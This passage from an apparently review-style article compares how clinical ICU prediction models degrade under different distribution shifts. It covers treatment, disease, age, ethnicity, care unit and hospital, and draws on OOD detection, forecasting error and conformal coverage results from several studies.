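- patients outside dynamic criteria, who do not qualify today but might tomorrow, for example because they are on a ventilator or still days from discharge
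- patients with a new disease, or one that was rare in the training data

Azizmalayeri and colleagues narrowed this to fixed attributes two years later, although Cinà co-authored both papers.

Zadorozhny and colleagues tried the second and third families on the Amsterdam data. They report no results for age, race or any other fixed group, so their experiments alone can't show whether changing attributes are easier to detect than fixed ones.

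The researchers' basic in-distribution (ID) group was the 15,695 patients on their last day in intensive care. Most of the treatment tests also counted eligible patients on earlier days as ID. Each row of data summarised the previous 24 hours in 56 features. They compared six detectors, and a normalizing flow was among the most consistent.

| OOD group | Cases | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Days from discharge | varies | Rises with the number of days; flow nearly perfect at 4 to 5 days |
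| On a ventilator | 15,374 | Higher novelty scores from most detectors; flow separated the groups best |
| On continuous dialysis | 1,610 | Same pattern |
| On noradrenaline or enoximone | 774 and 57 | Flow 97% to 98% |
| COVID-19 | 130 | Flow over 90%; three other detectors over 70% |
| Suspected COVID-19 | 140 | Flow over 90% |

Noradrenaline is a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, and enoximone strengthens the heartbeat. Detectors separated patients given these drugs far better than Azizmalayeri and colleagues' detectors separated any fixed group; their best result was 79.7%, for care units. If novelty scores were normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a detection AUROC of 97% would put the average treated patient 2.7 standard deviations above the average ID patient. The best result for the MIMIC-IV age split, 57%, would put the groups only 0.25 standard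 deviations apart. The two studies used different hospitals, features and detectors, so attribute type may not explain all of the difference between their results.

### Are the detectors finding severity?

Doctors judge a patient on the last day in intensive care well enough to leave, while a patient with five days to go is usually sicker. If the detectors were measuring severity, we would therefore expect detection to rise with days to discharge, as it did. Most detectors also detected patients who died in the unit more easily than patients who moved to another hospital's ICU, although only ten patients had died.

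Severity would be easy to detect from the inputs. No feature directly recorded ventilation, but the features included tidal volume (the amount of air in each breath), the share of oxygen in that air, the cough reflex, and scores for sedation and consciousness. Ventilated patients often differ from others on all of these. A detector could flag them even if they were not a new kind of patient, since many of the same people would have counted as in-distribution a few days later.

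This supports the earlier concern that a split by treatment is largely a split by severity. The high scores are also less useful than they look, because a hospital already knows which patients are on a ventilator or noradrenaline and could use a simple rule to withhold predictions for them. To test whether detectors respond to anything besides severity, a researcher could match each patient on noradrenaline with an equally ill patient who is not on it, then repeat the test. If detection fell from 97% to 60%, severity would explain most of the original result.

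COVID-19 is a better example of a shift that hospitals actually faced. But the flow also scored over 90% on suspected cases, some of whom presumably didn't have COVID-19, so it may have detected the breathing problems that made staff suspect the disease. The records also came from a separate Dutch data warehouse that researchers set up during the pandemic, so differences in data collection could have raised the score even though the patients were in the same ICU.

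None of these tests measured whether the model's predictions got worse.

### Forecasting vital signs when drug doses change

In *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models*, Xu, Konz and colleagues (2026) directly measured the errors of models that forecast nine readings, such as heart rate and blood pressure, at the next time point, given the patient's history and the treatment in between. The error measure was RMSE, the square root of the average squared error, averaged over the nine readings.

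The main experiment split 20,128 MIMIC-IV stays of patients with heart and circulatory diseases in five ways. The age split used the same five bands as BEDS-Bench, the disease split used four types of circulatory disease, and the era split used four periods from 2008 to 2019. For the vasopressor and sedative splits, the researchers ranked treated patients by peak dose and kept only the lowest and highest quarters.

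They trained each model on one group, tested it on the others, and averaged the errors over all pairs of training and test groups. The first column of results below is for a model trained and tested on the whole cohort.

| Model | Whole cohort | Age | Disease | Era | Vasopressor dose | Sedative dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last reading | 10.57 | 10.86 | 11.07 | 10.86 | 10.83 | 10.91 |
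| PatchTST | 8.93 | 9.68 | 9.18 | 8.92 | 12.15 | 11.60 |
| Chronos-2 | 8.88 | 9.55 | 9.12 | 8.86 | 11.70 | 11.35 |
| Causal Transformer | 9.08 | 9.72 | 9.30 | 9.05 | 10.45 | 10.28 |
| Treatment weighting | 8.12 | 9.65 | 10.55 | 9.40 | 10.55 | 10.38 |
| PhysioWorld | 7.95 | 8.41 | 8.26 | 8.15 | 9.42 | 9.21 |

PatchTST and Chronos-2 are general forecasting models. The Causal Transformer is designed to predict what would happen under different treatments. Treatment weighting gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their condition. PhysioWorld is the researchers' own model.

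PatchTST's error rose by 8% when the age group changed, by 3% when the disease changed, and not at all when the time period changed. It rose by 36% when the vasopressor dose changed and by 30% when the sedative dose changed, which made the model less accurate than repeating the last reading. Xu and colleagues state that every purely data-driven model degraded more under a change in treatment intensity than under any change in patients, but their table shows an exception. Treatment weighting had the same error when the disease changed as when the vasopressor dose changed, and a lower error when the sedative dose changed.

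Their explanation is confounding by indication, meaning that the dose reflects the patient's condition. Because patients receive vasopressors when their blood pressure is falling, a model can learn that more vasopressor means lower pressure. This association may work well enough among patients whose doctors choose doses in the same way, but fail when the link between dose and illness changes. Such a change would be a concept shift, whereas an age split in one hospital mostly changes which patients are present.

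Xu and colleagues set the doses to zero and checked whether each forecast moved in the direction that pharmacology predicts. PatchTST's forecasts did so 36% of the time and Chronos-2's 41%, both below the 50% expected by chance. The figures were 63% for the Causal Transformer and 86% for PhysioWorld.

PhysioWorld does better because it contains 70 rules about which way 28 drugs push each reading. It runs the same network twice and compares the results:

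Drug effect = forecast with the recorded doses − forecast with doses set to zero

Suppose the forecast for mean blood pressure is 62 with noradrenaline and 66 without it. The apparent effect is −4, which contradicts the rule that noradrenaline raises blood pressure, so the model replaces −4 with 0. It corrects its internal state rather than the final number, so the correction can influence later steps. The rules specify only the direction of each drug's effect, and the model learns the size from data. If two drugs push a reading in opposite directions, no rule applies.

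When the researchers reversed all the rules, forecasts became worse than with no rules. The benefit therefore seems to come from the pharmacology itself, not just from restricting the model.

### How much of the dose effect comes from the shift?

The table has no target-trained comparison, so some of the extra error may simply mean that patients on extreme doses are harder to forecast.

Chronos-2's results are a reason to suspect this. Xu and colleagues list the model as zero-shot, meaning they used it pre-trained, without training it on their patients, so its error shouldn't depend on which dose group supplied the training data. Yet its error rose by 32% on the vasopressor split, almost as much as PatchTST's. Repeating the last reading was only slightly less accurate for these patients than for the whole cohort, so their readings probably weren't much more erratic. A general forecaster might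 do badly on them because it extends a fall in blood pressure that treatment is about to reverse, but this is a guess.

PhysioWorld's results support the same conclusion. Its error rose by 18% on the vasopressor-dose split and 6% on the age split. Its forecasts usually respond to drugs in the right direction, so mistakes about direction can't easily explain all of the 18% rise. PhysioWorld's advantage over the best outside model on each split was also largest for age, at 12%, and was about 10% for each of the drugs.

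The dose splits are also more extreme than the age split. Removing the middle half of the treated patients leaves two groups that are far apart in dose, while 8 of the 20 age comparisons involve neighbouring bands, such as training on patients in their sixties and testing on those in their seventies. Comparing only the youngest and oldest patients would be closer to the dose test. Training size does not explain the pattern, since each vasopressor model was trained on about 1,900 stays, compared with 1,700 for age and 1,200 for disease.

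The dose splits also compare different patients under the same hospital's practice, whereas a new dosing guideline changes the doses given to roughly the same patients. The era split is closer to a real change in practice, since dosing habits probably changed somewhat between 2008 and 2019, and the general forecasters did no worse on it. So a dose split may exaggerate the effect of changing practice, just as an age split exaggerates the effect of an ageing population.

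Xu and colleagues repeated only the sedative test on their other cohorts, which included earlier patients from MIMIC-III and surgical patients from a hospital in Seoul. In at least one cohort, though not always the same one, each data-driven forecaster beat repeating the last reading by no more than about 2%, or did worse. This makes it less likely that the sedative result is peculiar to one group of patients. The researchers never trained on one database and tested on another, so we cannot tell from their work whether a change in dose disturbs a model more than a change of hospital. They also made splits by sex and care unit but left them out of the main comparison.

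### Care units and hospitals

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mortality models' margins of error, calculated with conformal prediction, remained valid across care units in MIMIC-IV and across hospitals in eICU.

Conformal prediction turns a predicted risk into a set of possible outcomes that should contain the true outcome for a chosen share of patients, here 90%. The researcher first takes a calibration group with known outcomes and gives each patient a score:

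s = 1 − the probability the model gave to what actually happened

A patient with a 20% risk of death scores 0.2 if they survive and 0.8 if they die. Suppose the threshold, which is the 90th smallest score among 99 calibration patients, is 0.7. A new patient with a 5% risk would score 0.05 for survival and 0.95 for death, so their set contains only survival. A patient with a 40% risk would score 0.4 for survival and 0.6 for death, so their set contains both outcomes. If new patients come from the same population as the calibration group, these sets contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time on average, but this guarantee can fail at a new site.

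A study by You and colleagues divided the test patients by whether their records contained a particular measurement, such as urine output. The coverage gap is the larger of the two groups' deviations from 90% coverage. These are the average gaps when all patients share one threshold, along with each model's AUROC at the new sites.

| Model | Gap, care units | Gap, hospitals | AUROC, care units | AUROC, hospitals |
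|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8.3 points | 4.0 points | 86.6% | 87.9% |
| Boosted trees | 6.0 points | 2.9 points | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Neural network | 5.8 points | 2.9 points | 78.3% | 78.8% |

The gap was about twice as large between care units of one hospital as between hospitals. The models ranked patients almost equally well in both tests, so the difference was mainly in the size of the predicted risks.

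But other differences between the two tests confound this comparison. For MIMIC-IV, the researchers trained on two care units and set the threshold on one. For eICU, they trained on about 60% of the 82 hospitals (roughly 49) and set the threshold on about eight. More varied training data should help a model at a new unit or hospital. The researchers also used different variables in the two tests and often divided patients by different measurements.

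The scoring favoured eICU too. Each MIMIC-IV test used one care unit, while each eICU test combined about 16 hospitals, whose errors can cancel out. If one hospital's sets are right for 86% of patients and those of another hospital of the same size are right for 94%, the combined figure is exactly 90%, although both hospitals are 4 points off. You et al. found that using separate thresholds for patients with and without the measurement reduced the logistic regression's gap by 1.9 points when they combined the hospitals, but by only about 0.5 points when they scored each hospital separately.

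Death rates probably explain much of the remaining difference. They ranged from 3.6% to 17.4% between the care units in the tests, but only from 8.1% to 10.9% between the combined groups of eICU hospitals. For the boosted trees in MIMIC-IV, the sets were right for 98.0% of survivors and 36.6% of patients who died. If those two rates stayed fixed, overall coverage in the units with the lowest and highest death rates would be:

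0.964 × 98.0% + 0.036 × 36.6% = 95.8%

0.826 × 98.0% + 0.174 × 36.6% = 87.3%

The same calculation for eICU gives 90.5% and 88.2%. Different death rates alone could therefore produce deviations of nearly 6 points between care units, but less than 2 points between the groups of hospitals.

A fairer test would train on two eICU hospitals, calibrate on a third and test on a fourth. Without such a test, these results show that a change of care unit can be a substantial shift, but not that it is worse than a change of hospital. The results still fit poorly with the near and far labels, which would class every care-unit and eICU test as "near" because each stays within one database.

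### Ethnicity and a change of country

*Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine* (May 2026) compares a fixed attribute with a change of hospital more directly. The researchers used three kinds of neural network to forecast blood pressure up to six hours ahead. They trained on 3,560 White patients from MIMIC-III and tested on patients of other ethnicities. Separately, they trained on MIMIC-III and tested in Amsterdam.

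The table gives the RMSE six hours ahead. For Amsterdam, the starting point is a target-trained model.

| Network | Boston, same population | White → other ethnicities | Increase | Trained in Amsterdam | Boston → Amsterdam | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRN | 10.58 | 13.20 | 25% | 11.97 | 28.74 | 140% |
| Causal Transformer | 10.34 | 11.35 | 10% | 12.26 | 18.10 | 48% |
| ACTIN | 5.22 | 6.02 | 15% | 12.18 | 13.65 | 12% |

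For the first two networks, the move to Amsterdam increased error much more than the change of ethnicity did. For ACTIN, the most accurate network in Boston, the two increases were similar. ACTIN's error was 8.4 higher in Amsterdam than in Boston, but a local model trained in Amsterdam also had an error 7.0 higher than ACTIN's in Boston, so only 1.5 of the increase came from the move. The local models had fewer than 2,600 patients in total to learn from, which may make the move look less harmful than it was. In Amsterdam, errors for predictions one hour ahead were about twice as large as those for two hours ahead, which is odd for a forecast and may indicate a problem in the data.

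The ethnicity results include no comparison with a model trained on the target group, so part of that increase may reflect patients who are harder to forecast. The test groups were also small, with 119 Asian, 383 African-descent and 143 Latino patients. ACTIN's errors for the three groups were 6.30, 6.55 and 6.49, which are too close to rank given how much they varied between runs.

Changing the training method removed about two-thirds of the apparent increase in ACTIN's error on other ethnicities, without any data from those groups. ACTIN normally learns a representation in which treated and untreated patients look alike, to reduce confounding by indication. The paper argues that this removes useful information about individual patients, and replaces it with a looser method that matches small random samples. With this change, ACTIN's error on other ethnicities fell from 6.02 to 5.49, while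 its error in the population it was trained on stayed at about 5.2.

The paper did not withhold any disease from training, so its results by disease category do not test unfamiliar diagnoses. The three categories (heart, neurological and infectious diseases) also contained only 247 test patients across three ethnic groups, an average of about 27 for each combination of disease and ethnic group. The disease split of Xu and colleagues tests unfamiliar diagnoses better, but all its patients had circulatory diseases, so it cannot show how a disease like COVID-19 would affect a model.

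### Comparing the sizes of the effects

These results are hard to rank partly because the splits overlap. Moving a model between the eICU hospitals that Ulichney and Coston compared also changes the patients' age and ethnicity. A care-unit split changes the diagnoses, treatments and death rate together. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of two hospitals whose different monitors would record different data for the same patient. Statistics on how the data differ may not be enough to tell whether the patients or the monitors caused the difference.

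The measures are not interchangeable either. A detection AUROC of 97% does not imply any loss of accuracy, and a 36% rise in forecasting error cannot be converted into points of coverage or prediction AUROC. Only rows with the same measure from the same study can be compared directly, and even those comparisons have the limitations described above. The table adds the sex result from BEDS-Bench and the typical loss between individual eICU hospitals that Singh and colleagues measured.

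| Split | Measure | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor or similar treatment, Amsterdam | Detection AUROC, flow | 97% to 98% |
| COVID-19, Amsterdam | Detection AUROC, flow | Over 90% |
| First care unit, MIMIC-IV | Detection AUROC, best detector | 79.7% |
| Vasopressor dose, MIMIC-IV | Increase in forecasting error, PatchTST | 36% |
| Sedative dose, MIMIC-IV | Increase in forecasting error, PatchTST | 30% |
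| Age, MIMIC-IV | Increase in forecasting error, PatchTST | 8% |
| Type of circulatory disease, MIMIC-IV | Increase in forecasting error, PatchTST | 3% |
| Era, MIMIC-IV | Increase in forecasting error, PatchTST | None |
| White → other ethnicities, MIMIC-III | Increase in six-hour forecasting error | 10% to 25% |
| Boston → Amsterdam | Increase in six-hour forecasting error over a local model | 12% to 140% |
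| Care units, MIMIC-IV | Coverage gap, boosted trees | 6.0 points |
| Groups of hospitals, eICU | Coverage gap, boosted trees | 2.9 points |
| Men → women, MIMIC-III | Prediction AUROC lost compared with a target-trained logistic regression | None |
| One hospital → another, eICU | Median loss of prediction AUROC | 1.8 points |
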